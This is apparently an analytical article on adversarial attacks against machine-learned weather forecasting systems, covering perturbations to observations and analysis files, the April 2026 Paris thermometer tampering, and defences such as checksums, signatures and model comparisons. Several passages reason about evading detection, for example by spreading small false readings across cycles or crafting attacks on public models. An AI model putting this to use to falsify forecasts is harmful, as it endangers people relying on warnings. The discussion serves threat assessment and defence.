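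An attacker could also look for a perturbation that works on many possible starting states, much as the GenCast attack already looks for one that works across many draws of the model's noise. Including a range of starting states would probably make the attack more reliable but weaker on any one of them. Researchers could test this with existing data, by calculating the perturbation from a forecast and then adding it to the ERA5 state that followed. (Someone who can alter the finished analysis avoids the problem altogether.)

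### Attacking without the weights

A black-box attacker tries a change, looks at the output and adjusts the next attempt. These attacks normally need many such queries, and Imgrund and colleagues put 1,000 at the very low end. If the target makes one forecast every 12 hours, 1,000 queries would take 500 days. The AIFS ensemble runs four times a day, so the same number would take 250 days.

Querying a forecasting system 1,000 times would be difficult for reasons beyond the number of days it would take. An attacker can test 1,000 small variations of the same picture on an image classifier, but every forecast starts from a different state of the atmosphere. The attacker would also see only the forecast made with the false data, not the one the centre would have made without it, so the ordinary differences between successive forecasts could easily hide the effect of a small perturbation. Each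 query would also involve tampering with real data and getting it past quality control, so the attacker would risk discovery 1,000 times before the main attack.

Imgrund and colleagues consider two ways around this. One is a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that works at many times. The other is to collect the target's published forecasts, use them to train a surrogate network that imitates the target, and calculate the attack on the surrogate. They expect the surrogate approach to be slow because the attacker can't choose the inputs.

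An attacker may not need to build a surrogate. GraphCast, GenCast and Pangu-Weather were all trained on ERA5, and anyone who can run one of them can try as many perturbations as they like without altering a real observation. For someone without the target's weights, attacking a public model and hoping the perturbation also works on the target is much more practical than querying a forecasting centre.

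### Keeping the forecast false

Suppose an attacker makes the Wednesday noon forecast show a gale for Friday noon. A centre that runs its model every six hours will make seven more forecasts before then. If the false data stop, new observations will start to correct the analysis, and the gale will probably weaken or disappear in later forecasts.

How long the attack has to last depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trading on energy prices might need only one false forecast that moves the market for an hour. Someone who wants a city to evacuate unnecessarily, or to stay put when a storm is coming, has to keep the forecast false until officials decide. Imgrund and colleagues alter the input to only one forecast in their experiments, and they acknowledge that a sustained attack would be more complex.

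The later false data also have less time to affect the weather in the model. If errors doubled every day, a change made 48 hours ahead would grow fourfold and one made 12 hours ahead would grow 1.4-fold, so the later change would have to be about 2.8 times as large to have the same effect. Errors left in the background by the earlier false data would make up some of the difference.

Persistence could help the attacker too, because each background contains information from earlier observations. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that an attacker could spread smaller perturbations over a longer period to make them harder to detect, though they didn't test this either. The earlier example of a single temperature illustrates the possible benefit if the attacker controls the only thermometer, its weight is one half, and the model neither damps nor amplifies errors. To make the analysis 1 °C too warm,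 the attacker would have to shift the departure by 2 °C in a single cycle, or by only 0.5 °C in each of four cycles.

The smaller shifts are harder to detect even if the centre combines all four cycles. If departures have a standard deviation of 1.4 °C, the single shift is 1.4 standard deviations, while the four smaller shifts move the average departure only 0.7 standard deviations from its expected value.

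Spreading the attack over several cycles helps the attacker less if there is also an uncompromised thermometer of equal accuracy. The attacker must then shift the reading by 3 °C in one cycle, or by 1.25 °C in each of four, and by at least 1 °C per cycle however long the attack lasts. The gap between the uncompromised thermometer's readings and the background also grows.

Spreading the attack over several cycles also makes the timing problem worse. With 12-hour cycles, the attacker has to insert the first of four false readings 36 hours before the last, so they must either choose the pattern using an older, less accurate forecast or revise the pattern as the weather develops.

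### Ensembles, other models and forecasters

An ensemble gives little protection if all its members start from the same false state. The attack on GenCast moved the ensemble's median, so its effect did not depend on a single noise sample. Operational ensembles are harder to attack in one respect, because forecasting centres also vary the starting states. A perturbation that relies on the exact position of a front may work in some members and fail in others, which would show up as unusual disagreement between members.

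Comparing the forecast with one from a physics-based model is a better check, at least when the attack exploits a flaw in the network. Imgrund and colleagues discuss running a physics-based forecast whenever a learned model predicts extreme weather, but reject this as a complete defence for two reasons. First, if the attack hides a storm, the learned model predicts nothing extreme, so nobody runs the second forecast. Second, a disagreement does not prove tampering, because learned models sometimes predict extreme events earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones.

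The first objection applies to a centre that runs its physics-based model only on demand. ECMWF and NOAA still run theirs routinely, so they could also look for storms that appear in the physics-based forecast but not in the learned one. NOAA's hybrid ensemble does part of this comparison automatically. If an attack removed a storm from all 31 learned members but 80% of the 31 physical members still showed it, the hybrid would give the storm a probability of 40%. That could be low enough to delay a warning, but the storm would still appear in the forecast.

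The second objection is harder to answer, since the two kinds of model often disagree even when there has been no attack. But a forecaster can issue a cautious warning without proving an attack, so comparing the models can reduce the harm even if nobody discovers why they disagree. An organisation that runs only a learned model would have to compare it with forecasts published by others.

People are also more likely to catch a fabricated storm than a concealed one. A forecast of once-in-a-century weather would attract attention, and forecasters could check it against satellite images and other models, but they have no particular reason to check a forecast of ordinary weather. Hiding a storm gets harder as it approaches, because the cyclone appears on satellite images and its rain on radar. Moving a known hurricane's forecast landfall may therefore be easier to sustain than hiding the hurricane.

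A missed forecast can be hard to explain even when nobody has tampered with the data. *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (Dineen, 2026) describes an April evening when five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City, after that afternoon's official forecast had given no chance of tornadoes. Several weather balloons in the region had gone up late or not at all that morning, possibly because of staff shortages, and this may have contributed to the error. If false data had caused the same failure, investigators would have had these ordinary explanations to consider first.

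The number of experienced people who can make such checks also varies. According to Dineen, more than 1,000 NOAA staff left in 2025 through dismissals and buyouts, including dozens of senior meteorologists at the National Weather Service. The government later tried to rehire hundreds, and a spokesperson said there was no evidence that NOAA's weather model had performed worse. But a model's average accuracy is weak evidence of whether a forecaster would have time to question one suspicious forecast.

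### The Paris thermometer

In April 2026 someone appears to have falsified a weather reading for money, using a much simpler method. Météo-France, the French weather service, has an instrument at Charles de Gaulle airport that supplies the daily temperature for Paris. Users of Polymarket, an online prediction market, were betting on the city's daily high.

The instrument recorded sudden rises on two evenings, to 21 °C at 7 pm on 6 April and to 22 °C at 9:30 pm on 15 April, according to Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG*. The probability of a temperature above 18 °C had been 1% on both days. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that bettors won about $34,000 in total, including $21,398 that one user won on 15 April. Betting on Paris temperatures on each of the two days was more than double that month's usual volume, according to Insurance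 Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

Weather enthusiasts online noticed the rise on 15 April (WMOT, 2026), and the winning bets drew other traders' attention. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports that a French weather association said it suspected a betting scam. Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police after its technicians examined the data and inspected the station.

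Météo-France told DL News that it based its complaint on physical findings on one instrument and an analysis of the sensor data. That is fairly strong evidence of tampering, but it doesn't show how the tampering was done. Press reports and online forums suggested that a hairdryer was used, which Newswav describes as an unverified claim. Travel Extra's headline attributes the hairdryer explanation to Météo-France, but the agency's quoted statement doesn't mention a hairdryer.

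The bets depended on the temperature reading itself, so whoever tampered with the instrument did not need gradients, knowledge of a weather model or a false forecast. The reading was also not combined with a background forecast or data from neighbouring stations, which would have diluted the error. In a forecasting system, a brief temperature spike at one station in a densely observed region should have little effect, even if it passes quality control. The case is therefore evidence that people will tamper with an official instrument for a modest sum, but not that they can control a forecast.

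The case also gives some idea of how quickly people respond. The second spike came nine days after the first, so nobody had stopped the suspected tampering by then. That delay would be far too long to protect a two-day forecast. But outsiders had a reason to examine these readings, because they were public and money depended on them. Outsiders would have no such reason to look for a small false change in thousands of satellite measurements.

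After the incident, the betting switched to data from Le Bourget, another Paris airport, according to Travel Extra. This avoids the suspect instrument, but the result still depends on one airport. The financial incentive is also growing. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that climate and weather trading on Kalshi, a rival market, had grown by 500% in a year and was on course for $1.1 billion annually. Kalshi has arranged to verify some outcomes with data from The Weather Company.

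Most of these bets reward falsifying a measurement more directly than falsifying a forecast. But if traders base their prices on public forecasts, someone who could falsify a forecast could also profit by betting against it before it was corrected.

### Two assessments of the risk

The white paper by Mahendran and colleagues came out in February 2026, two months before the first Paris spike. They wrote it for ECMWF under a contract held by Eviden, a technology company, and its views are their own. The Paris case does not contradict their statement that nobody has observed these attacks in operational systems, because they mean attacks on AI models, such as poisoned training data and altered inputs.

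The absence of known attacks suggests that crude or frequent ones aren't happening. But a rare attack designed to resemble ordinary forecast error could go unnoticed, especially if it hid a storm or slightly shifted a wind forecast.

The white paper's other main judgement, that an attack would take substantial expertise and sustained effort, is better supported. Imgrund and colleagues agree that an attack may be beyond typical cybercriminals, though they consider it a promising tool for nation states. Their published code makes the optimisation easier to repeat, but an attacker would still need access to influential data, a good approximation of the assimilation system and a way to handle an atmospheric state that is not yet known.

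Monique Kuglitsch, Jesper Dramsch and two colleagues are more worried about future risks. Their essay *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising* appeared in MIT Technology Review in July 2026, after the Paris case. Dramsch works on AIFS at ECMWF, and the other three work at research institutes and the European Commission. The four call the risks relatively manageable for now and expect monitoring to catch most tampering with a single station. They worry most that someone could remotely change the readings from many stations at once, each by a plausible amount, which they think existing quality control would struggle to detect.

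The mathematics of coordinated false data supports this concern, but the essay reports no experiment measuring how often such data would get through. The attack it describes is also harder than the one in Paris, because changing many stations' readings remotely means compromising their networks or a centre that collects their data. Uncompromised satellites and aircraft would still observe the same air. The Paris case therefore supports the essay's argument about motive much more than its argument about capability.

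*The risk of weather data sabotage is rising* describes threats ranging from a lone speculator, to traders who bias forecasts of renewable energy, to a state that triggers or suppresses a disaster warning. Only the first has a suspected real example. The traders are a more plausible next step than the state, because they could profit from a small regional error and would not have to invent a hurricane or maintain the deception for days.

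Both assessments recommend better monitoring and tests of how models respond to attacks. The essay puts more emphasis on speed, because careful checks can take hours or days and forecasts have to go out on schedule. It also calls for station operators, national weather services and forecasting centres to pass on warnings about suspicious data. Mahendran and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting, because issuing warnings is a matter for national governments. They propose voluntary codes of conduct that would include the Act's requirements for cybersecurity and human oversight.

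## When no assimilation step protects the model

Data assimilation weakens most of the fine patterns that a grid-space attack would use, but it protects a learned model only if the attacker's changes pass through it before reaching the model. An attacker who alters a finished analysis avoids it, because the assimilation has already run. A direct-observation model has no separate assimilation step, so its protection depends on how well the network has learned to combine observations.

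### Altering a finished analysis

An attacker who can change the analysis file before a model reads it controls the whole grid and knows its unaltered values, as researchers do in the laboratory. They may not need to change a file the user already has, since Ueyama and colleagues removed rain from a GenCast forecast by changing only the later of the model's two input grids. But controlling the whole input doesn't guarantee the forecast an attacker wants. Deng and colleagues produced only 65% of their target cyclone tracks by altering GraphCast's starting grids.

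Learned models need so little computing power that an organisation without a supercomputer can download an analysis and make its own forecasts. *Forecast-in-a-Box* (Remete, 2026) describes an ECMWF software package for doing this on desktop-like machines, with open models that start from ECMWF's open data. Malawi's national weather service is piloting it with a version of the Norwegian model Bris tuned for Africa, and ECMWF also intends the package for industry. Researchers also use downloaded analyses. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) describes a multi-year archive of AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecasts, all started from ECMWF analyses stored on Google's cloud. Google's newest operational model also starts partly from ECMWF's analyses (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026, *WeatherNext 3*).

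The number of users an altered file would reach depends on which copy the attacker changes.

| Copy altered | Forecasts affected | What remains for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One user's download | That user's | Every other copy of the same analysis |
| A public archive | Those of everyone who downloads from it | The producing centre's copy and any other archives |
| The centre's file before release | Potentially those of all outside users, and the centre's own if its models read the same file | Only other centres' analyses |

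False values in a delivered copy of an analysis do not enter the background forecast that the producing centre uses to make its next one. Each new analysis is therefore free of them, and the attacker has to alter every new file to maintain the deception.

Altering ECMWF's open data might not affect ECMWF's own forecasts either. According to *Extreme Weather Bench*, the public files have a grid spacing of 0.25 degrees, while the operational AIFS starts from a more detailed version of the analysis. Someone who runs AIFS from the public file can therefore compare the result with ECMWF's published AIFS forecast, which should be very similar. Users of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather lost this kind of comparison in May 2026, when ECMWF stopped running those models. A locally tuned model like the one in Malawi has no published counterpart, although its users can still consult other forecasts.

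### Checking the file

A cryptographic checksum is a short number calculated from the entire contents of a file. If the producing centre publishes the checksum, a user can recalculate it from the downloaded file and compare the two. A different file has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching a 256-bit checksum by accident, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a match for a good one. (Simpler checksums, designed to catch transmission errors, are easy to match deliberately.) Altering one temperature by 0.01 °C changes the checksum as thoroughly as adding a hurricane, so making a perturbation small and natural-looking doesn't help an attacker evade this check.

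A checksum gives little protection if the attacker can replace it along with the file. A digital signature solves this problem. The centre signs the file with a secret key and users check the signature with a public one, so an attacker who controls an archive can't sign an altered file without the secret key.

Neither method helps if the attacker changes the analysis before the centre signs it, or after the user has checked it. The later stage is easy to overlook because users often process the file further. For its AIFS forecasts, for instance, *Extreme Weather Bench* converted the analysis from a 0.25-degree grid to the AIFS grid. The converted file no longer matches the original checksum, so a user would have to protect it separately or repeat the conversion from a verified copy.

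These checks are much stronger than any available for observations, because a correct copy of the analysis file exists and the user only has to confirm that theirs matches it. A forecasting centre has no correct value to compare a temperature reading with, so it can only judge whether the reading is plausible.

#### The 2014 breach at NOAA

In September 2014, an attack compromised four NOAA websites and temporarily disrupted satellite imagery feeds, according to a brief account by Arif and colleagues. They cite the attack as evidence that government-run sensors and models are not immune to tampering.

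The breach is evidence only that outsiders can get into an agency's systems, not that they can insert false data unnoticed. The account describes an interruption, with no sign that anyone altered an observation, an analysis or a forecast. Users notice quickly when imagery stops arriving, and centres have routines for working without it, but an altered file that arrives on time causes no such disruption.

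### When a small change would be worth the trouble

An attacker with enough access to alter an analysis might simply alter the forecast instead. This is a strong objection to the threat model if the attacker is inside the centre that publishes the forecast. It is weaker if the attacker controls only the analysis feed, because users who run their own models produce the forecast later, on their own machines.

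Changing the input also has practical advantages for an attacker over editing the output. WeatherNext 3 produces 64 hourly forecasts for 15 days, or 23,040 maps of each hourly variable. An attacker who drew a false storm by hand would have to make it consistent across many of those maps, whereas a model started from a false state would do this automatically. An investigator who suspected that someone had edited the output and reran the model from the stored analysis would also get the same false storm.

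A false analysis can mislead a physics-based model too. A large change certainly would, since an attacker who controls the whole grid could add a cyclone to it. Whether a small change would depends on whether it exploits real atmospheric sensitivity. But physics-based global models need supercomputers, and the centres that own these normally start from their own analyses. Learned models are more exposed mainly because more people can run them from a downloaded analysis, which could be false.

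Users could also compare the file with another centre's analysis. This would reveal an added cyclone, but not necessarily a subtle change, because two untampered analyses already differ. If each has independent errors with standard deviation σ, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.41σ. Adding a perturbation of 0.07σ, about the size of the GenCast budget, raises this by only 0.1%.

Comparing forecasts is more promising than comparing analyses. A user could run the same learned model from both centres' analyses and look for a storm that appears in only one forecast. ECMWF found after upgrading its physical model that AIFS forecasts get somewhat worse when the character of the analysis changes, but a less accurate second forecast could still raise doubts about a gale that no other forecast shows. The comparison would be less useful against a modest error in regional wind, because forecasts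 from different analyses often disagree by that much.

A subtle perturbation is therefore worth the effort mainly against a user who checks whether the weather in the file looks normal but doesn't verify the file itself. Verifying a signature would expose even the smallest change, while a crude change works just as well if the user checks nothing. An attacker might also prefer subtle changes so they can use the same access many times, for example to profit repeatedly from small errors that look like ordinary forecasting mistakes.

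### Gradients that reach single measurements

GraphDOP is a direct-observation model from ECMWF. Its encoder converts 12 hours of satellite and ground-based measurements into an internal description of the atmosphere at 40,320 points, about 110 km apart. A second part of the network moves this description forward in time, and a decoder uses the result to predict future observations. The decoder can also predict what an instrument would measure where none exists, which is how GraphDOP produces ordinary weather maps. GraphDOP has no gain matrix and, in its original form, no background.

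*End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025) presents Aardvark Weather as a single learned model that can replace the whole chain from observations to forecast. It trains first on ERA5 and then on gridded observations, as *GraphDOP* explains, and its grid spacing is 1.41 degrees. Aardvark therefore learns partly from the results of traditional assimilation, although it doesn't need a new analysis for each forecast.

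In an ordinary system, an attacker needs both the forecast model's gradient and the gain of a separate assimilation system to work out how false observations would change a forecast. A direct-observation model maps observations to a forecast with a single network, so standard machine-learning software can calculate the forecast's sensitivity to every observation in one backward pass. A white-box attacker doesn't have to approximate the assimilation system, because the network's weights contain a learned equivalent. The attacker still controls only their own observations and needs a reasonable estimate of all the others.

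Some newer systems extend the gradients over several cycles. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) describes a model with learned assimilation and forecast modules, in which each forecast becomes the background for the next analysis. The developers pass gradients back through the whole sequence to train the model to correct its own errors over time. An attacker could use the same gradients to calculate how a series of small false readings would build up, which is much harder when assimilation and forecasting are separate programs.

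#### What GraphDOP responds to

In *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (2025), Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues calculated such gradients to check whether the model forecasts well for the right reasons. They trained a smaller version, with about 58 million parameters, on data from selected instruments, and could run the diagnostics on a single graphics processor.

One test examined a 12-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, an island in the southern Indian Ocean. Microwave satellite measurements could affect the forecast only if they came from south of about 18°S, and the most influential ones were to the west, where the island's weather usually comes from. Another test examined the pressure over Ireland as a storm arrived on 8 November 2022. For the 24-hour forecast, the most influential humidity measurements were just west of Ireland, around the storm. For the 48- and 72-hour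 forecasts, they were progressively further west, around the low-pressure systems of those days.

These patterns make physical sense. Assimilation and real atmospheric dynamics produce similar maps of influence, so the model has probably learned some of the same sensitivities. This is encouraging for forecasting but not for security, because an attacker could use the maps to see where and when false data would matter. The maps also don't rule out additional, unphysical sensitivities, since a few sensible-looking cases can't cover all the patterns an attacker might search.

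Laloyaux and colleagues also estimated how much each observation changed the forecast error, as centres do for physics-based models. They used GraphDOP's forecast from the previous 12-hour window in place of the background, and multiplied each departure by the average of two gradients of the error, one calculated from the predicted observations and one from the real ones. Over January and February 2023, most types of data reduced the 12-hour error, but two microwave channels increased it. As in 4D-Var, surface-pressure readings had more effect in remote places, particularly over oceans.

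The balance between instruments also changed with forecast length. The table gives the size of each source's relative contribution to the change in forecast error for temperature about 1.5 km up at weather-balloon stations around the Antarctic coast.

| Source | Forecast 1 day ahead | Forecast 4 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon temperatures at the same level | 3% | 0.5% |
| One infrared satellite channel | 2% | 3% |
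| One microwave satellite channel | 1% | 2% |

A trustworthy local station therefore gives less protection to a longer forecast, which depends on satellite measurements over a much wider area.

### What protection remains

Redundant observations still limit the effect of a false reading in a direct-observation model, but without a background, a lone false reading can have its full effect at once. Where there are no observations, GraphDOP falls back on typical weather, so its training provides a weak substitute for a background. Suppose temperatures at a place naturally vary by 5 °C and a thermometer has an error of 1 °C. The best estimate then gives the thermometer a weight of 25/26, so if it reads 2 °C too high, the estimate is 1.9 °C too high. With a background as accurate as the thermometer, the estimate would be 1 °C too high. With nine accurate thermometers alongside instead, it would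 be 0.2 °C too high.

The original GraphDOP also had no memory beyond its 12-hour window, so a false reading could not affect forecasts once the window had passed. According to ECMWF, the current prototype processes the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour steps. Earlier genuine data can therefore contradict a sudden false reading, but a false reading can also affect forecasts for longer.

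A well-trained network should also learn to smooth and dilute false data much as assimilation does. *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models* (2026) judges direct-observation models against the prediction of a Kalman filter in a linear system with normally distributed errors. A network that matched the filter would weaken fine patterns and share weight among instruments as the Kalman gain does. Real networks only approximate this behavior, and they learn it from ordinary errors, so their training does not require them to respond correctly to an unusual combination of errors that an attacker has chosen.

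#### Screening and noisy training data

GraphDOP's developers screened some of the conventional training data by removing readings that differed too much from an ERA5 forecast. They consider this dependence on a physical model temporary, and ECMWF (2025) describes an eventual aim of using no physical-model fields, even in quality control. The network's own predictions of the next observations could then replace the background in screening. They would share the background's weakness, because false data that have already influenced a prediction make similar data look more normal.

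For now, ECMWF could protect the prototype better by checking each reading against the 4D-Var background. This would take little extra work and add little delay, because the prototype draws its observations from the same store as 4D-Var and the background is ready before the new observations arrive.

Training on real observations may already have made the network less sensitive to extreme values. In most types of data that Laloyaux and colleagues examined, a larger departure generally had a larger effect on the forecast error, but the effect shrank again for the very largest departures. This requires the gradient to fall faster than the departure grows. Such a response would limit the effect of a single wildly false reading, but it would do much less against many moderately false readings, which are also more likely to pass quality control.

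Laloyaux and colleagues suggest screening observations by their estimated effect on the forecast error, but they have not yet tried it. The calculation requires data on the weather that followed, so the centre could use it only after the forecast time had passed. It might identify an instrument that repeatedly made forecasts worse, but not a false signal sent once to spoil a two-day forecast.

During training, GraphDOP also drops a random quarter of the satellite observations and half of the conventional ones in each window, which discourages reliance on any single reading. But if readings are dropped individually, the model will almost never lose all the data from one instrument type, so it gets little training in forecasting without one.

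### Withholding data at forecast time

McNally, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful weather predictions from observations alone*, tested a model trained on all its usual data by withholding one group of observations at a time from its forecasts for June to August 2022. The groups included conventional observations, infrared measurements and microwave measurements. They ran matching experiments with 4D-Var and the physical IFS.

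Losing data hurt the direct-observation model much more. It depended on microwave measurements far more than IFS did, and the researchers suspect that it relies on them too heavily. Without conventional data, it could not make useful temperature forecasts four days ahead for the Northern Hemisphere. By contrast, the analysis-based AIFS lost at most about six hours of skill when ECMWF's later experiments withheld a class of data from 4D-Var.

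The direct-observation model already had less redundancy than IFS. It used 17 channels from one infrared sounder, whereas IFS used five such sounders with 135 to 220 channels each. It also used nine microwave sounders, compared with 13 for IFS, and no satellite-navigation data. McNally and colleagues also think the physical equations may have helped IFS fill the gaps, and that further training without the withheld data might make their model more robust. They call these results preliminary and expect them to change.

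These experiments do not measure resistance to false data, but a model that fails without one class of observations relies heavily on that class. If those observations are false, accurate data from other sources may not correct the resulting errors.

Lean, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Nature*, trained a version of GraphDOP using only infrared imagery from two geostationary satellites. On the side of the Earth the satellites observed, the model placed a cyclone near Iceland quite accurately and reproduced the jet stream, although the imagery doesn't measure pressure or wind directly. Elsewhere, its errors were about as large as those of a forecast of typical weather. False imagery could therefore change a model's pressure and wind as well as its clouds. The effect should be smaller in a model that also uses data from other instruments.

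### How close these models are to operation

GraphDOP already competes with the physical model, IFS, on some measures. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics for June 2022. Near the ground, GraphDOP's temperature error started at 1.8 °C, against 2.4 °C for IFS at the same resolution, and stayed lower until the fourth day. Higher up, the two were about equally accurate for 24 to 36 hours, then IFS did better. GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter.

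ECMWF now runs two prototype direct-observation models every day, with grid spacings of about 100 km and 30 km. In slides from April 2026, Boucher and colleagues report that a forecast is ready 10 minutes after the last observations arrive, and they list quality control and the loss of an instrument among the unsolved problems. Rasp and colleagues say that producing and publishing a traditional analysis takes about three hours. A centre that publishes within minutes has less time to investigate suspicious data. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) also warns that relying on observations alone would make forecasts more vulnerable to interruptions and changes in calibration.

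WeatherNext 3 already uses observations directly in operational forecasting, alongside an analysis. Its inputs are two analysis grids six hours apart and the 12 latest hourly mosaics of geostationary satellite imagery. Each mosaic has 11 channels and a grid spacing of 0.1 degrees, so the 12 can hold about 850 million values. The newest mosaic is at least five hours more recent than the latest analysis, which lets Google issue a new forecast every hour.

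This imagery reaches the network without passing through 4D-Var. An attacker who controlled one satellite's data could alter only part of each mosaic. Altering the finished mosaics would be much like an image attack, because the attacker would be changing the pixels the network receives. The analysis grids would still supply genuine information about wind, temperature and humidity at many heights. Rasp and colleagues find that the fresh imagery improves mainly the first hours of the forecast, especially for rain, so false imagery would presumably do most of its damage there. Nobody appears to have published an adversarial attack on WeatherNext 3, GraphDOP or Aardvark, so their learned protection against deliberately false observations hasn't been measured.
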